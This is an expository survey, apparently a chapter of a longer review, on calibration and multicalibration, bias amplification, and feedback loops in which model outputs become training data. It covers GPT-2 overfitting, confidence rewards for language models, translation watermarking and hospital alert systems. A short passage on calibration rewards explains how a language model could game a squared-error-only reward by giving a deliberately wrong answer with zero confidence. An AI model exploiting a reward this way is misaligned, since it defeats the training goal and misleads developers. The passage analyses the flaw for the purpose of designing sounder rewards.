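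One experiment resembles a single round of data feedback. A "teacher" network trained on 5,000 or 10,000 photos labelled new photos for a "student" network. When the student had at most half as many photos as the teacher, it was about as accurate as a network trained on the same number of true labels. With many more photos, it was less accurate than it would have been with true labels. The test covered only one generation, so it can't show whether small errors would accumulate over many generations.

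### From the conjecture to consistent calibration

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the conjecture would imply consistent calibration for bias metrics that depend on the input only through a distinguishable feature with error δ. The conjecture limits the difference between outputs and labels for every function of that feature and the label that ranges from 0 to 1, including these metrics. For example, a tagger that fits its data exactly would only have to be capable of recognising women to preserve the share of women tagged "nurse". The inputs keep the same distribution throughout the loop, so a group that is recognisable at the start stays recognisable as the labels change.

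Taori and Hashimoto apply the conjecture to every possible labelling, as consistent calibration requires. Nakkiran and Bansal state it only for "natural" distributions, and say they don't know exactly which distributions or classifiers qualify. It is unclear whether a mixture of human labels and the outputs of twenty earlier models counts as natural. The small drift in Taori and Hashimoto's dog experiment suggests that such a mixture can be harmless, at least for an easily recognised class.

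The conjecture can also fail because a network is too weak or training stops too early. In the cat experiment, a simpler network that could not reliably tell cats from dogs did not confine its errors to cats. When a stronger network's training was stopped early, it had not yet learned the false labels, so it could not reproduce them. Taori and Hashimoto said in 2022 that distributional generalization had not been shown to hold for language models.

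### When classifiers exaggerate instead

Taori and Hashimoto cite two works as progress towards consistently calibrated training. One is *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022), which investigates when a classifier exaggerates an association in its data. Hall and colleagues sorted image classes at random into "positive" and "negative", then inverted some images to create two artificial groups. In one setting they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so about 80% of inverted images were negative. A model that called 85% of the inverted images negative and 85% of the others positive would have amplified the bias by 5 percentage points.

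The networks amplified biases of intermediate strength. They did not amplify bias when inversion carried no information about the class. On the simpler images, they also did not amplify it when inversion completely determined the class, because the bias could not grow any further.

The likely cause is that inversion was easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, the networks became accurate on images that fitted the association but did badly on the exceptions. Amplification was strongest at this stage and fell as the networks learned to recognise the classes. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two roles, so that the network had to predict inversion and the image's content defined the group, early training weakened the bias instead. In another test, they blended a picture of the class with one of the group. Amplification appeared once the group picture was clearly the more visible.

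Small networks amplified the bias more, probably because they relied on the easy cue, but amplification rose again in the largest networks. More training data generally reduced amplification, but networks trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the association at all. Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence, so a developer cannot predict it from calibration error alone.

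These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the conjecture. On the simpler images, a network trained to detect inversion was right 100% of the time, so the groups were fully distinguishable and outputs should have matched the labels within them almost exactly. On the harder images its accuracy was 96%, which leaves some room for a discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the networks did not fit their training data exactly, because training used randomly cropped and flipped images and a penalty on large weights. If that is not the reason, the conjecture is only approximate even in favourable conditions.

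Hall and colleagues suggest considering amplification when choosing the network size, the weight penalty and the length of training. This sometimes lowers accuracy, though the loss can be modest. The weight penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that maximised accuracy. The developer also needs to know each example's group, which may mean collecting sensitive information such as people's sex or ethnicity. Hall and colleagues tested only image tasks with two classes and two groups, and did not retrain any model on its own outputs. The later paper *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives theorems that predict when amplification occurs and compares them with experiments over 25 random seeds.

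### Overfitting a language model on purpose

Classifiers that fit their data exactly can behave like samplers, so Taori and Hashimoto tried to give a language model the same property. They trained GPT-2 for five times as many steps in each round and still generated text with beam search, which had produced more and more quotation marks in their earlier runs. The loss on the training text fell from 3.5 to 0.4, while the loss on new text rose from 3.5 to 6.4. Perplexity on new text therefore rose from about 32 to 599, where a perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

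After 13 rounds of feedback, the overfitted model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion, compared with 5.7 for ordinary beam search. The table's three measures of text quality all come from the first model, before any feedback. Coherence is the similarity between a prompt and its completion, as measured by a separate model, and Mauve measures how closely the generated text as a whole resembles human text.

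| Measure | Beam search | Overfitted, beam search | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks after 13 rounds | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Coherence (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Mauve (higher is better) | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Five-word sequences copied from training text | 11% | 25% | 2% |

Overfitting the model works, but nucleus sampling does better on every measure except toxicity and needs no extra training. On toxicity, the overfitted model came closer to the human text, ending 6 percentage points below it, compared with 8.5 points for nucleus sampling. So a developer who can change the decoding method has little reason to overfit the model.

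The result also gives only limited support to the conjecture, because a model that copies more human text will also copy more human punctuation, which could explain part of the improvement. Taori and Hashimoto point out that three quarters of the five-word sequences were still new, so the model was not simply reciting its training data.

The remedy was compared with a method, taken from research on feedback in healthcare, that discards the newly collected examples the model is least confident about. The table shows the differences from human text in the number of quotation marks per completion and in the percentage of completions that are toxic, the latter in percentage points.

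| Method, all with beam search | Quotation marks, first model | Quotation marks, after 13 rounds | Toxicity, first model | Toxicity, after 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +2.3 | +5.6 | −8 | −11 |
| Discard 5% | +2.0 | +4.1 | −8 | −15 |
| Discard 10% | +2.9 | +5.4 | −9 | −14 |
| Discard 20% | +1.5 | +0.8 | −9 | −12 |
| Discard 50% | +1.6 | +0.6 | −7 | −12 |
| Overfitting | +0.4 | +0.6 | −4 | −6 |

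Taori and Hashimoto conclude that overfitting is the most effective method for both statistics. For quotation marks, discarding half of the new examples reaches the same final value. The numbers are also noisy. Discarding affects only data collected after the first release, so the first models in the top five rows should be alike, yet their excess ranges from 1.5 to 2.9 quotation marks. The difference in toxicity is larger, but half or more of it was already present before any feedback. Taori and Hashimoto did not report coherence or copying for the models trained on filtered data, so the comparison leaves out the drawbacks of the two methods.

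### Private training

The other work that Taori and Hashimoto cite, *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022), takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses training methods from differential privacy to keep a model from depending much on any single example. At each step, the algorithm limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to the update. Replacing one training example then has little effect on the probability of ending up with any particular model.

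It follows that the model behaves similarly on training examples and new ones. The only difference between a training photo and a new photo from the same source is that the algorithm used the first one. Since using one photo more or less hardly changes the resulting model, any measurement between 0 and 1 must have nearly the same average on both kinds of photo. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the two averages differ by at most

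(e^ε − 1 + 2δ′)/(e^ε + 1),

where ε and δ′ are the two privacy parameters and smaller values mean more privacy. With a negligible δ′, the limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, but 46 points at ε = 1 and 76 points at ε = 2.

This guarantee ensures that the model behaves similarly on training inputs and new ones, but not that its outputs match the labels. A tagger that calls every healthcare worker a nurse meets it perfectly, because it does so on both old and new photos. To get consistent calibration, a developer would also have to make the outputs match the labels on the training set. If they match there to within a, and the guarantee allows a further difference of b, the error on new data is at most a + b. Strong privacy prevents the model from memorising individual labels, so the developer could not achieve the match by fitting every label exactly and would have to match the proportions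 in some other way, such as sampling.

Kulynych and colleagues tested whether a correction made during training still works on new data. Their main example was a collection of celebrity photos in which accuracy was lowest for blond men. A common correction is to use photos from rare groups more often during training. With ordinary training, this barely helped on new photos of blond men, but with private training it improved accuracy on them as intended.

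For privacy parameters between 2 and 12, the correction reduced the largest accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with private training alone. It also lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points, and private training is often already less accurate than ordinary training. Accuracy fell more on a dataset of plants and animals with a very small minority group. At these privacy levels, the theorem allows differences of at least 76 points, so it can't explain why the correction carried over so well.

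Adding noise without the other parts of private training can avoid some of the loss in accuracy but gives up the guarantee. On a dataset of online comments, training with noise alone reached 71.9% accuracy in the worst-served group, compared with 64.3% for the same correction with a standard weight penalty. On the celebrity photos, the best noisy version scored 88.5% and the best standard one 89.0%. Kulynych and colleagues measured accuracy across groups, not the proportions of labels in the outputs, so their experiments don't show whether private training would limit drift.

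### Constraining proportions at prediction time

A developer can also correct a model's outputs as a batch without changing the model. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) did this for models that label the people and activities in photos, after finding that one such model labelled too many cooking photos "female". The method requires the gender proportions in the outputs for each activity to be within a margin of those in the training data.

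The method enforces the requirement through Lagrangian relaxation, which turns a constraint on a whole batch into small adjustments to individual scores. If too many cooking photos are labelled "female", the program subtracts a penalty from that label's score for cooking and chooses the best labels again. It keeps adjusting the penalties until the proportions fall within the margin. The first labels to change are those where the options had the closest scores, so the loss of accuracy can be small. Zhao and colleagues reported almost no loss, and bias amplification fell by 40.5% on this task and 47.5% on an object-labelling task. If the first reduction applied equally to cooking, the excess of 17 percentage points would fall to about 10.

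The method works only if the model gives different photos different probabilities. If every photo has a two-thirds probability of "nurse", any penalty large enough to change one tag changes them all, and the share tagged "nurse" drops from 100% to zero. A program would then have to break ties at random, which amounts to sampling.

The choice of target also matters under repeated retraining. Suppose the outputs stay within 5 points of the latest training data and the model supplies 80% of the new labels. Taori and Hashimoto's theorem then allows an average drift of up to 25 points, because the target moves with the dataset. If the developer instead keeps the proportion in the original human data as the target, the outputs stay within 5 points of it in every round. That fixed target may become outdated if people's habits change, and the method protects only the proportions that the developer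 has listed.

### Drift within one long text

For language models, even sampling does not fully solve the problem. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including tokens it generated itself, so an unusual token can lead to text unlike anything in the training data, where the model's predictions are worse. If each token's probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points in total variation distance, the distribution of a 100-token text is off by at most about 10 points. For a 1,000-token text, this calculation gives no useful limit.

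A check on this drift compares the model's entropy while it generates text with its average cross-entropy loss on human text. The two would be equal, a condition known as entropy calibration, if the model's probabilities exactly matched those of human writing. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the entropy of generated text rose as the text grew longer. During the collapse in Zhang's experiments, by contrast, entropy fell from one retraining to the next.

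Their correction makes the model slightly less likely to choose tokens that would leave it uncertain. In the version that looks one token ahead, let q(w) be the model's probability for the next token w, and h(w) the entropy of its prediction after adding w. The corrected probability is proportional to

q(w) · e^(−αh(w)).

A developer chooses the number α that gives the lowest loss on human text. The slope of this loss with respect to α is the average of h after the tokens that people chose, minus its average after tokens drawn from the corrected model. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. The correction cannot raise the loss on the text used to choose α, because α = 0 gives back the original model. This is another case where minimising a proper loss enforces calibration for one chosen test. The main drawback is the computation needed to get the model's next prediction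 for every candidate token.

The drift seems to persist in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured it in models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that errors accumulated at a similar rate across that range. Using a simplified theoretical model, they attribute the slow improvement with size to the many rare items in language, which remain hard to learn even from much more data.

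Developers usually control the drift by excluding improbable tokens, as nucleus sampling does. This improves the text but makes it less varied, and any training data the model produces then lacks the excluded tokens. Cao and colleagues prove that it is possible in principle to lower the entropy without increasing the loss, but their proof assumes a procedure that can fit models to predict the entropy of future text.

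## Tests of multicalibration algorithms and calibration rewards

The theorem on large neural networks suggests that, at least for simple groups, ordinary training may leave few errors for multicalibration algorithms to correct. Experiments have to test whether correcting them is worth the extra data and computation.

### What correction adds to ordinary training

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. Five were tables of records, such as mortgage applications, two were text and two were images. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as older people or Black women. They trained six kinds of model on the tables, from decision trees to small neural networks, and used larger networks, with up to 90 million parameters, for the text and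 images.

The tests compared the correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and the game-based methods of Haghtalab and colleagues with older methods that ignore groups. One older method, isotonic regression, fits a single rising curve that converts each original prediction into a new one. The table shows the results for a survey of medical spending. It reports a smoothed version of expected calibration error for the group where that error is largest.

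| Model | Ordinary training | Correction algorithm | Game-based method | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

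Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were already well calibrated overall, and neither multicalibration method produced a statistically significant improvement in their worst group. The other models started with larger errors, and multicalibration helped them. Isotonic regression helped naive Bayes nearly as much, but it did not help the decision tree or the support vector machine.

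The correction algorithm reached the same error, and the same accuracy of 83.5%, from all six starting models. This is probably because its best setting reserved all the data for correction, which Hansen and colleagues allowed, and left none for training the starting model. If so, the algorithm built a new predictor from scratch instead of repairing naive Bayes. Without correction, the neural network had an accuracy of 86.4%.

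On three of the other tables, correction lowered the worst-group error of the already calibrated models by at most 0.01. On the mortgage data, where ordinary training had left larger errors, it lowered them by 0.03 to 0.07.

Correction also requires holding out data from training. A neural network usually fits its training examples so closely that it looks calibrated on them, so the algorithm needs examples that the network has not seen. On the mortgage data, the split that gave the lowest worst-group error reduced the neural network's accuracy by about 2%. The loss in accuracy was most noticeable when Hansen and colleagues held out 40% to 80% of the data. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and the best settings varied across datasets and models.

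The correction algorithm helped more with text and images, where it lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for instance from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that examined tissue images. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. For a classifier of toxic comments, its worst-group error was 0.032, compared with 0.043 for both multicalibration methods. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first, since it needs no tuning, and checking whether the worst-group error is low enough.

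Later work has mostly tried to make correction easier to use. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) add a set of small decision trees to an existing model. Each tree can split on the model's prediction and on group membership, and standard software can fit all the trees at once. Jin and colleagues prove that if a second round of fitting would lower the squared loss by at most a, and rounding the final predictions raises it by at most b, the multicalibration error is at most √(a + b). For example, if a and b are both 0.0002, the error is at most 0.02.

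In experiments on tables, images and text, this method matched or beat two earlier multicalibration algorithms, and ordinary training alone was often not enough. These results are compatible with the earlier benchmark, because the uncorrected models for tables were linear and the main comparison did not include isotonic regression.

Rounding only at the end also lets a developer choose the number of prediction levels after training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon caution that this does not remove the burden of rounding, because the trees must be able to express more complicated corrections, which take more data to learn. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) instead tries to reduce the need for reserved data by measuring and correcting the error with weak labels, which carry only partial or noisy information.

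### Auditing a model by predicting its losses

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer can check a model for multicalibration by training a second model to predict the first one's losses.

Every predicted probability implies an expected loss. If p is the true probability, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p), or 0.16 for a prediction of 0.8. The actual loss differs from this estimate by

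(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The right side contains the prediction's error, y − p, so a second model can improve on p(1 − p) only by finding cases where that error is predictable. Such cases violate multicalibration.

Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for everyone, but the true rate is 0.9 in one half of the population and 0.7 in the other. The model is calibrated overall, and its average squared loss is 0.16, as its predictions imply. But the loss averages 0.10 in the first half and 0.22 in the second, so a second model that can tell the halves apart will predict the losses better than the first model's own predictions do.

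Gollakota and colleagues define the second model's advantage as how much lower its squared error is than that of p(1 − p). If the advantage is a, there is a multicalibration violation of at least a/2. Conversely, if there is a violation of size β, with errors weighted by 1 − 2p, then some second model has an advantage of at least β².

A developer can use this to audit the first model in practice. The developer calculates the model's loss on labelled cases, fits an ordinary regression that predicts the loss from the features and the model's prediction, and checks on new cases whether the regression predicts the loss better than p(1 − p) does. The developer doesn't have to list any groups, because differences between the two estimates show where the errors are.

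The audit cannot detect miscalibration at a prediction of 0.5, because the squared loss there is 0.25 whatever the outcome. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone would pass even if the event happened 90% of the time. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with other proper losses, whose blind spots are at other predictions.

They tested the audit on two tables from the 2024 benchmark, using the same six kinds of model and four kinds of regression. The regression's advantage grew with the calibration error in the worst group. Among the poorly calibrated models, the advantage was also larger in groups with larger errors. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, it was negligible in every group, consistent with the finding that these models leave little to correct.

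A regression may also use information that the first model never had, such as a doctor's notes. If it predicts better than the first model, the notes could improve the predictions, even if the first model had made the best possible use of its own features.

### Groups based on topics and reasoning

For a language model, the probability that matters is often the chance that an answer is correct. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used multicalibration to estimate this probability for Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had the model answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked it in a separate prompt whether each answer was correct. They took the initial score from the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

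A program formed topic groups by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorting the questions into 27 to 42 overlapping clusters per benchmark. For the reasoning groups, another language model, Gemma4-31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each reasoning trace, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or retracted an earlier claim. Each of these ten questions defined a group. A version of the correction algorithm then adjusted the scores, using answers already marked as right or wrong.

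Grouping answers by features of their reasoning can reveal calibration errors that cancel out within a topic. After scores were corrected by topic alone, computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average score of 76.1% and 74.7% of them correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

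The table shows the average squared loss on new questions. For comparison, the second row gives the loss from assigning every answer the same score, equal to Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that benchmark.

| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same score for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Calibrated overall | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
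| Calibrated by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Calibrated by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Calibrated by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The initial scores were worse than a constant score on every benchmark. Overall calibration fixed that but improved little on a constant score on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so most of the useful information came from the groups. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the loss by between 4.5% and 15.0%, while calibration within topics stayed about the same on average. Part of this gain is possible without a second language model. On MMLU, combining topics with groups based on the length of the reasoning and on words such as "perhaps" lowered the loss to 0.118.

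The gain was smaller when the task was to detect unsafe responses. Topic groups alone gave a loss of 0.107, and adding the ten reasoning groups lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102, but the squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.062 to 0.106.

Extra groups can make predictions worse. In an example from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common cases have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6, and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two cases, the algorithm corrects both and leaves the third off by 0.4. If the developer adds a group containing everyone, the algorithm first moves both scores of 0.2 to 0.8, the average true probability for those cases. All three cases then have a score of 0.8, and the algorithm stops because the remaining error is within the example's large tolerance. The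 final squared loss is higher than with one group.

Corrections also depend on the questions used to fit them. Fedorova and colleagues fitted the scores on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all twelve combinations. Using topic and reasoning groups together always beat using topic groups alone, and using reasoning groups alone did better than using both in eleven combinations. But scores fitted on PopQA did worse on MMLU than the initial scores, with the loss rising from 0.233 to 0.269 when both kinds of group were used. Qwen3-8B answers 21% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 83% of MMLU questions.

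### Finding miscalibrated groups without naming them

A developer still has to decide what to look for when defining topic and reasoning groups. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for regions of similar inputs where a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

The method starts from the error on each example, the outcome minus the predicted probability, which is mostly noise. It trains a network to place examples so that those with similar errors should end up close together, then averages the errors of neighbouring examples. Mixing overconfident and underconfident examples brings these averages close to zero, so the network is trained to make them as far from zero as possible. The network could do this by isolating every example and fitting noise, so a penalty on examples with too few neighbours discourages that.

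Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the method on all 48 combinations of twelve language models and four datasets. For each combination, they compared the overall calibration error with the error in the worse of two regions, one overconfident and one underconfident. The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 combinations, where the worse region contained 41% of the test examples on average. In several model families, the variation between regions increased with model size.

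They also used the map to correct the probabilities. Isotonic regression and a similar method reduced the overall error but often made predictions worse where they had been good. Correcting by region reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without this side effect.

All twelve were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The method also does not explain why a region is miscalibrated, and a region may not match any group the developer needs to protect. So a lender that must treat qualified applicants from a poor community correctly still has to test its model on that group directly.

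### Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence

A developer can also make calibration part of training. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so training does not encourage the model to report doubt.

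Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is

0.7 · [1 − (1 − q)²] − 0.3 · q² = 0.49 − (q − 0.7)².

The best confidence is therefore 0.7, which earns 0.49 on average. A confidence of 1 earns 0.40, and 0.5 earns 0.45. An answer with probability p of being right earns at most p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

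Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, whereas the honest 70% answer would lose 0.21 on average. Even with the correctness reward, a logarithmic penalty can still make a deliberately wrong answer score better, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would lose about 0.69 on average and gain only 0.5 for correctness. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any bounded proper loss, if the developer gives correctness enough weight.

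They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both paragraphs were missing for two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (with ten bins) on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, error |
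|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, 37% of the HotpotQA answers were wrong and the calibration error was 0.37, as it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. The combined reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets the calibration error was still 0.21, which is too high for a user to rely on the stated confidence.

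When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered its calibration error from 0.39 to 0.10 and raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 72.7%. Training with the ordinary reward gave 72.9% accuracy and an error of 0.26. A separate confidence model also had an error of 0.10, and it gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the combined reward. But a developer who uses a separate confidence model has to train and run two large models.

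The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which helped, but the reward mattered more. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, while the model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.34 when asked for one. Damani and colleagues measured calibration over whole datasets, so opposite errors in different topics, like those in the computer-security answers, could cancel out and still give an error of 0.03.

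*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites 2026 work that compares reward functions for calibrating confidence, as well as work that supervises confidence during reasoning.

### From fixed data to repeated retraining

None of these experiments retrained a model on data that its own outputs had changed. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, but Damani and colleagues based the reward on fixed reference answers, so a wrong answer could not become the standard for judging later answers. To test whether multicalibration keeps a feedback loop stable, researchers would have to run the same loop with and without it and compare the outputs with new human labels after each round.

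The failed transfer from PopQA to MMLU suggests that a correction fitted to one set of questions can do harm on another, so a developer whose data change between rounds may need to refit it each time. Both refitting and the loss-prediction audit require new human labels.

The combined reward could even increase drift. In the earlier example, people tag 67% of the photos of female healthcare workers "nurse". A model trained with this reward receives an average reward of about 0.45 for answering "nurse" with a confidence of 0.67, but only 0.11 for answering "doctor" with a confidence of 0.33. It would learn to tag every such photo "nurse", as argmax prediction does, even though its stated confidence would be calibrated. A developer who stored the confidence with each tag could still use it to sample the training labels.

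A developer might also use reliability scores to decide which answers to keep for training. If the scores are calibrated, keeping only answers that score at least 90% ensures that, on average, at least 90% of the kept answers are correct. But it also removes most examples from subjects where the model is usually unsure, so the next model would see fewer examples of the questions it most needs to learn, even though the scores were accurate.

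## What deployed systems show

In deployed systems, developers have seen model outputs return as training data, and have seen people act on predictions in ways that may have changed the outcomes. Separately, Meta has applied multicalibration to hundreds of models in daily use. These findings do not establish whether multicalibration reduces drift.

### Translations that return as training data

Google's translation developers collected training data by searching the web for pages that existed in two languages. By 2011, many of these pages were machine translations from free services. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) checked the source code of the pages they had collected for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog-English material, 44.5% of the Hindi-English material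 and 41.9% of the Galician-English material.

These were the three worst-affected languages, and the figures describe the translations that Google's search found, not all text in those languages. They may also be too low, because the check misses machine-translated text that someone pasted into a page. Venugopal and colleagues did not measure the harm to later models, but their count shows that machine output can make up half of a real training set, a share that Taori and Hashimoto later used in their simulations.

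Their remedy was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would let Google recognise its own translations and leave them out of training. It works because most sentences have several acceptable translations. A secret function turns each candidate translation into a string of bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the system prefers candidates with more 1s unless they are noticeably worse. Suppose it always has two equally good candidates, each with one random bit. At least one of the two bits is a 1 in 75% of cases, so about 75% of the bits in the published text are 1s. In ordinary text, 100 bits contain 59 or more 1s less than 5% of the time, so a document with 75 is almost certainly Google's translation.

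Changing one word would scramble a whole sentence's bits, so Venugopal and colleagues also tested a version that computes bits for every sequence of three to five words. An edit then affects only the sequences containing the changed word. In French, this version recognised 77% of the watermarked text and wrongly flagged between 5% and 8% of other text. The system scored about 26 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, and this version of the watermark lowered its score by 0.2 points. The tests used translations produced for the purpose, not text found on the web.

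Filtering out watermarked text changes the mixture of human and machine data but not the model's error δ. If half of the new text came from Google's system and the filter worked as well as in the French test, about 20% of the remaining text would be machine-generated. Under Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, this would lower the limit on average drift from 2δ to 1.25δ. The filter would not catch translations from a competitor's system.

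### The cutoff in Wisconsin

The predictions of Wisconsin's dropout system could affect its later data only by changing pupils' outcomes. The system compared each pupil's predicted chance of graduating on time with a threshold of 78.5%, allowing a margin of about 3 points on either side. It labelled pupils below about 75.5% high-risk and those above about 81.5% low-risk. Each year it labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk.

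Pupils just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would show the effect of the label. Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils within one point of the high-risk cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, and estimated a jump of about 5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimated jump was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both estimates are in the expected direction, but neither establishes a jump. Farina and Perdomo nevertheless cite the Wisconsin study as having shown one.

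A jump would matter because the older proofs that retraining converges assume that a small change in the model causes a proportionally small change in the data. Suppose that pupils just below the cutoff get help that raises their chance of graduating by 5 points. Lowering a pupil's score from 75.6% to 75.4% then changes their chance of graduating by 25 times as much as it changes the score. For a change from 75.51% to 75.49%, the ratio is 250, and it grows without limit as the two scores get closer together on either side of the cutoff. If a model gives every pupil the same score, as in the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, the whole population jumps at once. The proofs no longer apply because they require a single finite sensitivity L that covers every pair of models.

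Real scores are spread out, so the problem is milder than the alternating example suggests. Only about 1% of Wisconsin's pupils were within a point of the high-risk cutoff. Lowering every score by a point would move about half of them into the high-risk category. If the 5-point effect is real, another 15 to 20 pupils in a year group of about 65,000 would then graduate on time. The state's overall graduation rate could therefore respond quite smoothly to small changes in the model, even though an individual pupil's chances would jump at the cutoff.

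The feedback loop was also very slow, because each 8th-grade model was trained on data from pupils at least five years ahead of those it scored. The earliest scores in the study are from 2013–14, so on this schedule the 2018–19 model was the first trained on pupils who had been scored. The pupils it scored were due to graduate in 2023, the year the system ended. The system therefore ran for only about one full cycle, too few to show whether errors grow.

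### Hospital models and the outcomes they change

In hospitals, a model's warnings can affect its later training data much faster. If staff treat a patient after a warning and the patient recovers, the record shows danger signs followed by a good outcome, and a model trained on such records may underestimate the danger.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, a system that has warned of deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. For 100 consecutive alerts, the researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians agreed with 30 alerts and disagreed with 34, and the researchers classed the other 36 as expected. Agreement was associated with what clinicians did next, which suggests that alerts influence care, though clinicians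 may also have agreed with alerts about patients they would have treated anyway.

That part of the study observed a real ward but simulated the retraining. In the version closest to the ward's figures, 10% of alerts for patients in danger prevented the bad outcome. The model's ability to rank patients changed by less than 2% with each retraining, but the changes added up.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, found much larger losses. Despite the title, they simulated both the deployment and the retraining, using real patient records from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. They then changed some deaths in the next period to survivals, as if doctors had acted on correct warnings, and retrained.

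When 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors who did not trigger it) fell from 44% to 27%. This relative loss of 39% is the top of the 9% to 39% range that HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* gives for the study. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings.

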